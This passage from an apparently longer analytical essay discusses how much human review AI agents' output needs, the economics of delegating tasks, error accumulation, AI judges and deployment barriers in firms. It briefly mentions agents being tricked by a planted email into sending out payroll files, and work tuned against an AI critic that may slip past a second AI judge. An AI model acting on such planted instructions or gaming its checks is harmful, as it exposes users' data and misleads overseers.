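| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

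At 250 words a minute, an engineer who set aside four hours a week could read about 1 percent of what her agents produced, and reading all of it would take more than the 168 hours in a week. For non-technical employees as a whole, reading everything their agents produced would take about half the working week. Nobody needs to read all of it, because much of what an agent writes is of no interest once the job is done, and tests can check part of the code. But 250 words a minute is a comfortable pace for a magazine, and a lawyer checking a contract reads far more slowly.

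Employees have responded by building tools and procedures for managing agents, which the study calls "meta-work". Meta-work rose from 10 percent of the average employee's interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relies on an article in the Guardian, gives the figure as 22 percent of employees' time, but those sessions could take up a much smaller or larger share of the day. The estimate comes from an automatic classifier applied to one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. Meta-work includes dashboards, plans for other agents and written instructions as well as reviews, so only part of the 22 percent is checking.

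Some meta-work should also reduce the need for people later. Fortin reports that the number of standing instructions for Anthropic's agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year, and a good instruction saves somebody from answering the same question again. Customers similarly said in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising work around AI.

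Much of the demand for people's attention looks avoidable. One engineer compared the agents to children who report an unopened juice box as urgently as a cut finger. Agents also kept asking another employee for T-shirts and mugs long after that person's job had changed, because an old document still named them. An agent that could tell what was urgent, or who was responsible, would shorten the queue of requests without anyone having to work faster.

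Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, because it appeared shortly before Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a company that sells agents would rather find the bottleneck in its customers' attention than in its product. But more output than customers can read is an odd selling point, and the 424 hours might alarm a cautious buyer.

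The evidence on output is harder for outsiders to judge, because Anthropic published totals and charts without the underlying data. The company also tripled in size within a year. To separate the effect of AI from that growth, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had started using agents with 74 who hadn't. The first group added much more code after the change. The researchers concede that the engineers chose when to start, and they note that "More code does not necessarily mean better code or business impact" (quoted in Token Runner, *The Missing Junior*, 2026).

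Anthropic is also not a typical employer. In an earlier study of its engineers, it acknowledged that they get early access to the newest tools and work in a relatively stable field. A firm with less practice might take longer to answer its agents, but if it ran only two or three, its staff could probably read the agents' output.

### When it pays to delegate

All this reading is worthwhile only if enough of the work turns out to be usable. Delegating a task to AI saves money on average when

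P × H > A + R

where P is the chance that the result is acceptable, H is what it would cost a person to do the task, A is the cost of running the AI and R is the cost of reviewing its work. The firm saves H only when the AI succeeds, but it pays A and R every time.

Take a task that would occupy a person for ten hours, with one hour to review the AI's version. The simplest calculation assumes that the reviewer always judges correctly, that her time costs the same as the worker's, and that a failed attempt is worthless, so that someone has to do the job from scratch. It also ignores the time needed to write the brief. The average cost, in hours of a person's time, is then:

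| Chance of acceptable work | If the AI costs nothing to run | If a run costs as much as one hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| 16% | 9.4 | 10.4 |
| 60% | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The task takes ten hours without AI. If the agent is free to run, delegating is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 10 percent. A 16 percent chance, roughly Claude Fable 5's success rate on the Remote Labor Index in July, therefore brings a small gain. If a run costs as much as an hour's work, the break-even chance rises to 20 percent, and delegating at 16 percent brings a loss.

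Whether an agent saves money can depend a good deal on wages. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. That would buy one hour from a consultant who charges $150 an hour, as in the table's last column. It would buy seven and a half hours from a freelancer who charges $20 an hour, and in that case an agent that used the whole budget would need to succeed 85 percent of the time.

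The least certain assumption is that review takes an hour. A reviewer can reject a corrupted file or an eight-second video almost immediately. If she needs six minutes for each failure and a full hour only for good work, the break-even success rate for a free agent falls to about 1 percent. Better agents make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes take longer to find, so longer reviews offset some of the gain from a higher success rate. The judges on the Remote Labor Index needed only 11 minutes on average, but they could compare the work with a professional's finished version, which a client who needed the AI wouldn't have.

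Reviewers also miss some bad results. If a reviewer misses one in ten, and each miss adds 100 hours of lost time, the average loss at a 60 percent success rate is 0.4 × 0.1 × 100, or four hours. This reduces the expected saving from five hours to one. At a 16 percent success rate, the average loss is more than eight hours, which exceeds the saving.

The tasks that stand to gain the most from AI may also need the most review. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Peter McCrory, who also worked on the staff study, describes earlier research in which AI raised productivity most on complex work. He says Claude can put together an overview of research in minutes, but whether the overview has any value depends on the user's ability to evaluate it.

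### How errors build up over a long job

A longer job gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds independently with probability q, and a single mistake spoils the result, the agent completes an n-step job with probability qⁿ. At 99 percent per step, it completes a 100-step job about 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, about 90 percent of the time. A reviewer who caught and fixed nine in ten mistakes as they happened would raise the per-step success rate from 99 to 99.9 percent, but she would have to check all 100 steps.

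Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the formula underestimates how many jobs an agent will complete. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half its jobs and gets 2 percent of steps wrong on the rest. It still gets 99 percent of steps right on average, but it completes 57 percent of jobs instead of the 37 percent the formula predicts. A reviewer who could tell the two kinds of job apart could also focus on the error-prone ones.

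Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how damage builds up in practice. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and asked for edits that another edit could reverse. In one task, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, and in a fresh session it merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect editor would reproduce the original exactly, so a computer could measure the damage without an expert. Each run had ten of these round trips, or 20 edits in all. The best three models did as follows:

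| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

On average, these models lost about 25 percent of a document's content, but the damage grew more slowly than the first round trip would suggest. Opus 4.6 kept 94.2 percent of the content after the first round trip and 73 percent at the end. If it had kept losing content at the initial rate, it would have ended with 55 percent. Uneven damage probably explains much of the difference, because some documents lost almost nothing.

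Severe failures, which Laban and colleagues define as round trips that lower the score by at least ten points, account for about 80 percent of all the damage. The models often handled several edits almost perfectly and then ruined part of the document all at once, so a good record over the first few edits is little reason to stop checking. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly changed it. A ledger might therefore have the right number of entries but the wrong amounts, which is harder to notice than a missing page.

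The test is harsher than ordinary work because nobody looked at the document between edits, but milder because most documents were only a few pages long. GPT-5.4's final score was 91 percent on documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) but 60 percent on documents ten times that size. Giving four of the GPT models a basic set of tools made their results slightly worse, though Laban and colleagues say a better scaffold might help. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models preserved the files without loss.

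The newest models in the study date from March 2026. OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7 to 71.5 percent in 16 months, so current models very likely damage documents less. They would still need to improve a great deal before a bookkeeper could stop checking their work. In the study, a model counts as ready for a field if it scores at least 98 percent after 20 edits, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields.

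### Can AI do the checking?

If people can't read everything, the obvious remedy is to have AI read it. The Center for AI Safety tried this on the Remote Labor Index. It built a judge, itself an AI agent, that opened the AI's work and the professional's in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center adjusted the judge's threshold so that it passed about as many projects by four earlier systems as human judges had, which was 3.3 percent. Then it tried the judge on two newer models:

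| Model | Human judges accepted | AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overrated the new models by a factor of two to three. Even if it passed every project that deserved to pass, at most 35 percent of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted were good enough.

In the Center's view, the judge fails because checking this work requires the same skills as doing it. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, the judge has to open the 3D model and turn it around, and agents are still bad at operating that kind of software. The judge may also fail because the newer models revised each project with an AI critic until the critic approved it or the money ran out. Work that has already passed through one AI critic may be unusually good at getting past a second, whatever a client would think of it. The experiment can't separate the two explanations,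 and both may be true.

A judge this unreliable can still save people time. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so developers can use it to track progress. It can also filter results before a person reviews them. If a free agent succeeds at the ten-hour task 6.25 percent of the time, delegating loses time, because each result takes an hour to review and saves an average of only 0.625 hours of work. If the judge screens the results first, a person reviews only the 18 percent it accepts. The average review time per task falls to about 11 minutes, and delegation saves nearly half an hour overall. This is the best case, in which the judge is free and never rejects good work, but it shows how an AI checker could reduce the human share of the job long before anyone trusted it to approve work on its own.

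Laban and colleagues had similar trouble with a general-purpose judge. When they asked GPT-5.4 to compare documents before and after editing, its ratings explained at most 25 percent of the variation in actual damage. Writing a separate program for each field worked. The one for recipes, for example, extracts the ingredients, quantities and steps and compares them one by one. Writing programs for 52 fields was a lot of work, but a firm would do it only once for each kind of document and could then run the program on every edit. Such programs can be used to check that nothing has changed by accident, but not whether the edit was a good idea.

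Using several AI reviewers helps if they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss a fifth of the faults, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only one in 25. Blahunka used one reviewer from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, presumably for this reason. But models trained on much the same text are likely to miss some of the same faults, and adding more such models would not catch those.

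### Checking samples or outcomes

The other reply is that people never did read everything. Auditors test a sample of a company's transactions, and factories test a sample of their parts. If a share e of the items contains errors, checking n of them at random will find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 1 percent of an AI's outputs contain errors, a reviewer who checks 300 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. So if the reviewer finds none, the error rate is probably below 1 percent. For a firm whose agents process 10,000 invoices a month, that means checking 3 percent of them.

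Sampling is much less useful to the consultancy. If it checked thirty AI-written market reports and found them all sound, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 percent. The same limit applies to Mazeika and colleagues' check on their human judges. All 50 of the rejected projects they chose at random had deserved to fail, but the error rate could still be up to about 6 percent. A sample's results also apply only to the model that produced the work, so a firm that changes models every few months has to take a new sample each time.

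A reviewer's chance of catching a failure also depends on where she looks. If one of ten round trips fails severely and she checks only three, she will miss the failure 70 percent of the time. She would do better to sample the finished document instead. If the failure had garbled a tenth of the entries, comparing twenty entries with the original would reveal it 88 percent of the time. But a severe failure can also be a single wrong number, which a small sample would probably miss. Laban and colleagues, for example, designed their scoring so that changing 200 grams of butter to 800 would count heavily against a recipe.

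A firm can also skip the review and judge the work by its results. This suits software, because a company can release a change to a few users and withdraw it if something breaks. Anthropic's study compared code that agents had written with code that the same person had written by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase, and found no difference in how often somebody later deleted or reversed it. This is encouraging for code that nobody could have read in full, but the comparison misses any faults that the engineers haven't had time to notice.

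Outcomes are a poor substitute for review when they come late or can't be undone, as with the consultancy's forecast for Poland.

### Weak links

Economists have a family of models for work in which one bad step can ruin the rest. The best known is the O-ring model, which Michael Kremer published in 1993. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains that the name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Gans and Goldfarb's formula, which multiplies the qualities of the tasks together, belongs to this family.

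Because the qualities of the steps multiply, improving one step raises overall quality in proportion to the product of the others. If five other steps each have a quality of 0.95, raising the quality of the final check by 0.1 adds about 0.08 to the whole, compared with 0.1 if the other five are perfect. So automating the other steps well makes the remaining human step more valuable, as with Gans's lawyer. The economist David Autor made the same point in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes. Consistent with this, Wilmers and colleagues found that managers at Anthropic increasingly look for judgement and autonomy when hiring and put less weight on technical expertise.

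In the strictest weak-link model, output simply equals the worst step. Growth models usually allow something in between:

Y = (average of xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here xᵢ is the amount of work that goes into task i, and ρ describes how well more work on one task can make up for less work on another. When ρ is negative, the tasks are complements. As ρ becomes more negative, the formula approaches the strict weak-link case.

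*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a model of this type to ask what happens if AI can cheaply do every task except a fraction f. If AI supplies almost unlimited work on its tasks and people all move to the remaining ones, output rises by a factor of

f^(1/ρ − 1)

In the strict case, the ceiling on output is 1/f times its original level, where f is the share of tasks people keep. Amdahl's law gives the same ceiling for infinitely fast agents. If people keep 80 percent of the tasks, output can rise to at most 1.25 times its original level. If they keep 10 percent, it can rise at most tenfold, or a hundredfold with a milder ρ of −1.

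The size of the gain depends heavily on people moving to the tasks that are left. If nobody can switch, the gain with f at 10 percent falls from a hundredfold to tenfold when ρ is −1, and disappears in the strict case. A bookkeeper whose work has been automated can't immediately start signing audits. So for a while, the economy could produce many more drafts without having more people able to approve them.

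These are one-off gains, and economists disagree about whether AI would also make the economy keep growing faster. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the debate. In Jones and Tonetti's 2026 model, AI can automate both production and research, but growth still slows because human labour improves slowly and other tasks can't fully replace it. In another 2026 model, growth can accelerate without limit (a "growth singularity") despite the bottlenecks, if automation advances quickly enough. The disagreement is largely about whether f keeps falling. As long as people can keep moving to the remaining tasks, each halving of f at least doubles output. Once f stops falling, the extra gains stop too, however capable the agents become at everything else.

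None of these models can predict when f will stop falling. *GATE* (2025), which simulates AI automation, uses a single fixed value for how much human and AI work depend on each other, but acknowledges that the real relationship is more varied and will change. It also lists factors it leaves out, including regulation that could require humans to keep doing lawyers' and judges' tasks even after AI could do them cheaply.

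## Which ordinary barriers slow deployment inside organisations?

Ordinary practical problems, as well as laws, can stop the share of tasks that people keep from falling further. A firm may lack a login, clean records, a contract with the right clause or a manager willing to rearrange people's jobs. These deployment barriers slow diffusion, the spread of an existing technology through firms and professions.

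Some of these barriers protect something valuable, while others only slow work down. One way to tell them apart is to ask who would lose if the barrier were removed. If the consultancy's agent could open every file in the oven maker's sales system, the oven maker might lose control of its prices and its customers' details. But nobody would lose anything if someone deleted the two wrong distributor lists from the shared folder.

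### Most firms use AI but see little effect

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of firms use AI, and that younger and more productive firms are more likely to use it. Yet nine in ten executives reported that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

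Part of the explanation is that people who "use AI" may use it very little. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week. If each of those hours saved another hour, the gain would still be less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Firms also tend to use agents within one team. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57 percent of organisations used agents for multi-stage work, but only 16 percent used them for processes that crossed several teams or ran from end to end. Anthropic sells agents, so the true shares may well be lower.

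The executive survey is more credible. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, research teams at the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie University asked identical questions in the four countries. Still, an executive can easily miss a productivity gain of 1 percent, and the paper came out early in 2026, before the current models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Urges Slower Frontier AI as Adoption Outpaces Earnings Gains* (2026) reports a later survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, which questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June. Of these, 44 percent said their organisations were scaling AI up, and 37 percent reported a positive effect on earnings. McKinsey asked different people a different question, so comparing the two surveys doesn't show how much changed between them.

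The executives expected somewhat larger effects over the next three years: 1.4 percent higher productivity, 0.8 percent higher output and 0.7 percent fewer jobs. Employees expected AI to increase jobs at their firms by 0.5 percent. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also found little sign of an overall fall in employment in the near term, based on a separate survey of nearly 750 executives. Larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, while smaller ones expected modest growth.

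Totals like these can't show whether weak models or outside obstacles kept the effects small. Interviews inside firms give better evidence, because people can describe something that worked in a trial and explain why nobody uses it.

### Records an agent can't reach

Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. They placed each company on a six-level scale according to the most advanced use that was part of its regular work, leaving experiments aside:

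| Level | What happens at this level | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff use AI tools on their own initiative | 0 |
| 1 | The company provides AI assistants | 7 |
| 2 | Agents handle limited tasks, such as reviewing code | 4 |
| 3 | People direct several agents that share out the work | 1 |
| 4 | Agents write complete software from a general request | 0 |
| 5 | Agents monitor, repair and rewrite software by themselves | 0 |

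Four of the twelve companies had experimental systems that went beyond what they used every day. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues traced the reasons people gave for holding back to two root causes: agents can't reach much of the knowledge they need, and companies have no accepted way to approve what agents produce.

The knowledge that agents lacked was spread across code, requirements, design documents and regulations that different people maintained in different places. It was rarely secret, but there was often more of it than an agent could process at once. Some companies also had their own programming languages, hardware and definitions, which rarely or never appeared in models' training data. One participant called this "an unfair comparison between the developer and the agents" because the agents didn't have all the information.

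Buying a search tool only partly solved the problem of finding information in company documents. At one company, ordinary retrieval answered direct questions about well-organised documents but failed when the answer depended on combining a requirement, a regulation and a piece of code. A system that recorded links between documents did better, but staff had to set its boundaries in advance for each use, and a cloud version could search only what the company had stored in the cloud. Another company loaded its internal documents into a database for its agents, then found that keeping the database up to date took substantial work because the software changed constantly.

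The only company at Level 3 had most of its work on one cloud platform and little legacy software. This fits the idea that old systems hold firms back, though one company isn't enough to prove it. For the consultancy, getting the agent a login to the client's sales system would be easier than telling it which distributor list to trust, which someone would have to keep doing as the lists changed.

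Access rules slow deployment, but they also guard against real risks. An agent that works under an employee's login can open everything the employee can, including payroll files the employee has never needed. It may also read a web page or an email written to trick it into sending those files elsewhere. A login with narrower access limits the damage. Some companies in the study went further and kept their data on their own premises, which often meant running smaller models that participants found less capable than the large ones in the cloud. These companies accepted weaker models to protect confidential material, and a better model from an outside vendor would not by itself change that decision.

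### Output that nobody has a way to approve

One company in the study had to meet safety regulations and had built an experimental system to assess risks. Its agents broke possible malfunctions into parts, judged how severe each would be and drew up a table of safety requirements. A person made only the final evaluation. The company didn't put the system into regular use because a tool for safety work must have documented limits, and nobody could document the limits of a system that might give different answers to the same question. One participant explained that people need to know a tool's bugs and weaknesses before they can rely on it in daily work.

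This rule can favour a less accurate tool. Suppose an old program misses 3 percent of hazards, always of the same known type, and an agent misses 1 percent with no pattern. Engineers can send the old program's weak cases to a specialist, but they would have to check everything the agent does. Even when the rule keeps out the more accurate system, it protects people who might otherwise get hurt, so it shouldn't be counted as friction.

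Approval also complicates purchasing. One company needed continued access to earlier versions of a model so that it could reproduce old results. If it bought from an outside vendor, it would need a contract guaranteeing that access. Buyers of ordinary software can often keep an old version running for years, but a customer who rents a model over the internet depends on the vendor to keep it available.

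Tests and code-analysis tools caught many specific faults but couldn't confirm that a program did what its designers intended. Every company at Level 2 therefore still had a person verify the output, and one safety-regulated company required two people to review code. The two root causes also make each other worse, because a reviewer, human or automatic, has to judge a result against the requirements and may miss the one the agent broke if they are spread across four departments.

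Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues recruited people through professional networks, which skewed their sample towards companies already interested in AI, and they relied on one person's account at each of four large companies. Some of the deployment barriers they list are also limits in what the models can do. For example, a model that writes poor code in a company's private language lacks ability as well as information. Most of the uses they heard about were closely related to coding, where compilers and tests can partly check the work, so approval is probably harder to get in fields such as market research.

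### Rules that reserve work for professionals

The economist Michael Webb, who has worked at DeepMind and for the British government, expects professional bodies to resist changes that would hurt their members, and to succeed for a long time. He discussed this on the podcast 80,000 Hours when GPT-4 was still new. He had compared jobs' exposure to AI with their pay, and found that exposure rises with pay until about the 88th percentile. Robots had mostly threatened low-paid jobs, and software had mostly threatened middle-paid ones. Many of the well-paid jobs that AI can affect belong to doctors, lawyers and accountants, whose professional bodies set standards and can influence how many people enter the profession.

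Webb gives the example of a language model that prescribes a drug for a pharmacy to dispense. He thought models were already roughly good enough to do this, but asked whether it would be legal in ten years. He thought the speed of AI progress doesn't determine the answer, because "you can always pass a bill to say no."

Webb concedes that such groups may often have good reasons. A prescription rule protects patients from the wrong drug and gives them somebody to hold responsible, but it also protects doctors' incomes. The wording of a rule is some evidence of which purpose dominates. A sufficiently good AI system can meet a rule that requires evidence of a low error rate, but no improvement in the system will satisfy a rule that requires a licensed doctor whatever the error rate.

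Nobody needs a licence to write a market report on Polish ovens, so the consultancy has only its client's contract and its own reputation to consider. This is one reason to expect AI to take over market research sooner than auditing, other things being equal.

### The cost of fitting AI to one workplace

Even a permitted and reliable system may cost more than it saves. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* works through the case of a small bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system that did all the checking would save

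5 × 0.06 × $48,000 ≈ $14,000 a year

which is far less than such a system would cost. If it cost $144,000 a year, a bakery would need 50 bakers to break even. The general condition for automating a task is

n × t × w > C

where n is the number of workers, t is the share of their time that the task takes, w is their annual pay and C is the yearly cost of the system, including the work of adapting it to the firm.

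The Brookings article applies this reasoning to 414 visual tasks in the American economy. It surveys people who do the tasks about how accurate a replacement would have to be, estimates the cost of building one, and compares that cost with wages. Most of the tasks were technically possible to automate, but those that were also worth automating accounted for only 23 percent of the pay for visual tasks. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

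That 23 percent is a poor guide to knowledge work today. The researchers assumed that firms would pay to train vision systems for their own use, whereas one language model serves thousands of customers. In their alternative scenario, which is closer to this, providers would sell a shared system to whole industries at competitive prices, and it would be cheaper than human labour for tasks that account for as much as 88 percent of the pay.

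Even with a shared model, some work has to be done locally. If connecting an agent to the oven maker's sales system takes 80 hours and saves eight hours per report, the consultancy needs ten reports to recover that time, and it may never write that many for this client. For a large bank that writes a thousand similar reports a year, the 80 hours would hardly matter.

Agents can also write some of the connecting software themselves. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article about Anthropic's interviews with its customers, describes a chemical plant quality inspector with no programming experience who used Claude to build a program that monitors filtration rates. But somebody has to maintain these programs. The operations director of a large law firm dropped a plan to build a recruitment dashboard with AI because a commercial one cost only $30 to $100 a month. At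 $50 an hour, two hours of repairs a month would have used up the saving.

### Workers who keep the time they save

The interviews come from Anthropic's *Working with AI*. The company's economists conducted 66 interviews with people at 58 American businesses, including start-ups, century-old firms, law firms, hedge funds and trucking companies. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the businesses for range, not as a representative sample. All of them already used Claude. The study therefore left out any company whose security department had refused to buy it, and probably understates the barriers that come before a purchase.

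One executive discovered that employees were hiding that AI saved them ten hours a week because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. A private equity manager suspected that some people at the companies he invested in were basically working half days. When two partners at a law firm called in an assistant named Mark to talk about his use of AI, he feared for his job. They only wanted to know how he wrote his prompts, because his letters were better than his colleagues'. Mark told interviewers that he didn't want to share his methods with anyone.

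Employees who hide the time AI saves them have good reason to. Suppose an analyst automates ten hours of her 40-hour week. She can keep those hours free by saying nothing, but if she tells her manager, he can fill them with extra work for the same pay. If four analysts tell him, he can manage with three. A firm that wants to hear about these savings has to let its staff keep some of the benefit, and figures reported by Huxiu suggest this is rare. Of the AI uses for which people said whether there was a gain and what it was, 55 percent raised the company's output, 19 percent cut its costs and 7 percent directly benefited employees, including just 1 percent that gave them more time off. The remaining 19 percent presumably brought no clear gain.

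These shares count every use equally, whether it tidies a spreadsheet or creates a new product, and they depend on what the interviewees knew or chose to reveal. Hidden savings would be missing from the 1 percent. They would also be missing from the executive surveys, since a firm's output and payroll stay the same when analysts finish the week's work early without telling anyone. Nobody knows how common this is, and a few anecdotes aren't enough to show that it explains much of the gap between adoption and results.

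When employees keep a method secret, it spreads more slowly to their colleagues. Employees who refuse to cooperate can stop a project altogether, because a company that wants AI to take over an expert's work often needs that expert to write the instructions and judge the results. One employee told the interviewers that cooperating would be like building your own coffin. Some managers began each day with AI-generated reports on their staff's workload and errors, and could ask why somebody had slowed down during a particular hour. Such reports make it easier to find time that employees hide, but they also give employees another reason to distrust the tools.

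At one company, an agent checked documents against the company's rules before human reviewers approved them. Managers hoped to double the reviewers' speed and cut the reviewer hiring planned for the next year by more than 90 percent. Some reviewers could finish a document in two minutes, while others still took more than ten. Managers struggled to persuade reviewers to handle twice the work and considered rewarding them with gift cards. The slow reviewers may have been protecting their jobs or a comfortable pace, but they may also have been reading the documents more carefully, and a company can't tell which by measuring only speed.

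### Jobs that have to change together

An equipment manufacturer found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but it dropped the feature because it had nobody to answer customers' questions in all ten. The translation was useful only if another department changed as well.

AI can also save one person effort while creating work for others. Interviewees described "Claude grenades", long AI-written messages that enthusiastic users sent to colleagues, including seven pages of instructions for an IT team. At 500 words a page and 250 words a minute, seven pages take 14 minutes to read. If twenty people read them, that would take more than four and a half hours in total, though producing them might have taken the sender a few seconds. Wilmers and colleagues found the same shortage of attention among Anthropic's own staff.

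Anthropic's customers linked their most valuable uses of AI to reorganising work. Some companies merged the jobs of product manager, designer, programmer and tester, so that one person could take a product from idea to release. Others moved people to tasks they had never had time for. A project manager at a construction company used to phone every site each morning and turn the answers into a daily report for clients. An agent took over both tasks, so the manager could talk to clients about the important problems.

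This may show that reorganising work makes AI more valuable, but companies are also more likely to reorganise around a use that already looks promising, and the same interviewees described both the value and the changes. The finding is also convenient for Anthropic, because it implies that disappointed customers should reorganise rather than cancel their subscriptions. Writing about an earlier study, Axios noted that Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary. The practical examples are still persuasive, since even a very good model could not have given the manufacturer a support department.

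Redesigning jobs is slow partly because people already hold them. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two-thirds of the companies told Anthropic they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described eliminating a position and dismissing the person who held it. Most of the reduction came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. Ten companies hired more because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools.

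These results look very different from the executive survey, in which nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment. Anthropic's customers are unusually committed to AI, and it is easier to say "we would have hired more" than to find the effect in headcount figures. In both studies, though, firms reduce jobs at least partly by hiring fewer people. Altiorem's *Firm data on AI* reports that the executives expected about two-thirds of the job reduction to come this way.

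In the 80,000 Hours interview, Webb explains why firms prefer to cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. If half of a fast-food chain's workers leave within six months, the chain can automate their jobs and stop hiring. This approach takes longer where people stay longer. A department that loses 10 percent of its staff each year and replaces nobody takes between six and seven years to shrink by half, even if an agent could do all its work tomorrow.

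Contractors have less protection than employees. Nine of the companies in Anthropic's study cut outside contracts for work such as programming, customer service and legal tasks, and one financial firm dropped more than 100 overseas contractors. Weaker protection is probably only part of the reason. A company that sends work abroad has already separated it from other jobs, written instructions for it and decided how to judge whether the result is acceptable, which is much of the preparation needed to give the work to an AI agent.

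Hiring fewer beginners could create a new barrier later. Someone who has never written a legal document may struggle to judge one drafted by AI, so a firm that stops training juniors may run short of people who can approve its agents' work. One law firm in the study has junior and senior lawyers revise AI drafts together. It is too early to say whether the juniors will learn as much this way as they would have by writing the drafts themselves.

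### Telephone switchboards and factory motors

Deploying a new technology can take decades. Webb gives the example of telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a board. An automatic replacement existed in 1892, but the number of operators in the United States kept rising until 1920, when AT&T was the country's largest employer. The last operator's job disappeared in about 1980, almost ninety years after the invention.

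Webb attributes the delay to fixed costs, because AT&T had to convert each exchange separately. If converting a village exchange with one operator cost as much as that operator earned in 20 years, AT&T would need 20 years to recover the money. A city exchange might cost ten times as much to convert, but by replacing 100 operators AT&T would recover the money in two years. So AT&T started with big cities and converted the smallest places last.

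This explains why automation took so long to finish better than it explains why it started slowly, because the city exchanges had the most to save from the beginning. Some of the early delay must have had other causes, and the first automatic switches were much cruder than the ones that replaced the operators. Telephone use was also growing, so the number of operators could rise even as machines took over some of the calls.

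Factories that adopted electric motors faced a different kind of delay, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with one large motor, changed nothing else, and gained little. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Few owners wanted to abandon a factory that still worked, and the surge in American manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s.

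Webb says electricity and information technology each took about 30 years to reach 50 percent adoption, counting from the dates economists usually give for their arrival, 1894 and 1971. Computers and software still made up only about 2 percent of the equipment and other capital in the American economy in 1990, but 8 percent by 2000. When the interviewer asked whether the technology was improving during those years or the world was catching up with it, Webb answered that it was "very much both".

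Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar general argument for slow diffusion. The comparison with factories seems to me the stronger of the two for knowledge work.

A consultancy that gives every analyst an AI assistant but keeps the same meetings, drafts and approvals is like a factory that installed a large electric motor but kept its old drive shafts. As in the telephone example, connecting an agent may never be worth the cost for some small firms and unusual clients.

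Measured by the share of firms that use it at all, AI has spread much faster than electricity or computers did. The executive survey found that 69 percent of firms were using it about three years after ChatGPT appeared. But this measure includes firms where AI does very little of the work, so it reflects how easy AI is to try more than how quickly firms reorganise their work around it.

Converting to AI should also be cheaper than rewiring a telephone exchange. Firms can access the model over the internet, and agents can do some of the work of sorting records and writing the code that connects the model to existing systems. A firm that has organised its files for one model can reuse them with the next, whereas each telephone exchange needed its own new switch.

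AT&T was also a monopoly, so no rival could force it to hurry. The consultancy may face competitors with no old process to convert. Huxiu reports that six start-ups in Anthropic's study estimated they would need four times as many staff on average without AI. If firms like these win customers, AI can spread through an industry even while older firms barely change. Start-ups can't avoid licensing rules, however, since a new audit firm also needs a qualified auditor.

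In one respect, AI is harder to deploy than the automatic telephone switch was, because its results can take longer to check. A caller who reached the wrong number knew at once, so AT&T could find out within days whether a new exchange worked. The oven maker may wait years to learn whether its forecast for Poland was accurate.

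## Does progress now come mainly from better use of existing ability?

The AI models that firms already pay for might be able to do far more work with better tools, instructions and procedures. Firms may be in a similar position to factory owners who gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their machines. Several people in the AI industry have made similar arguments, but they disagree about where the unused ability is.

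In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) thought that models already had unused ability and that simple fixes would release it. OpenAI attributes the unused ability to how people use ChatGPT, because most users ask it for much less than it can do. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at Anthropic, claimed in 2025 that present training methods would automate white-collar work if somebody collected enough data on each job. A consultancy that uses an AI agent for market research might build the agent a better scaffold if Aschenbrenner is right, teach its analysts to ask for more if OpenAI is right, or wait for a developer to train a model on market research if Douglas and Bricken are right.

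### What counts as unhobbling

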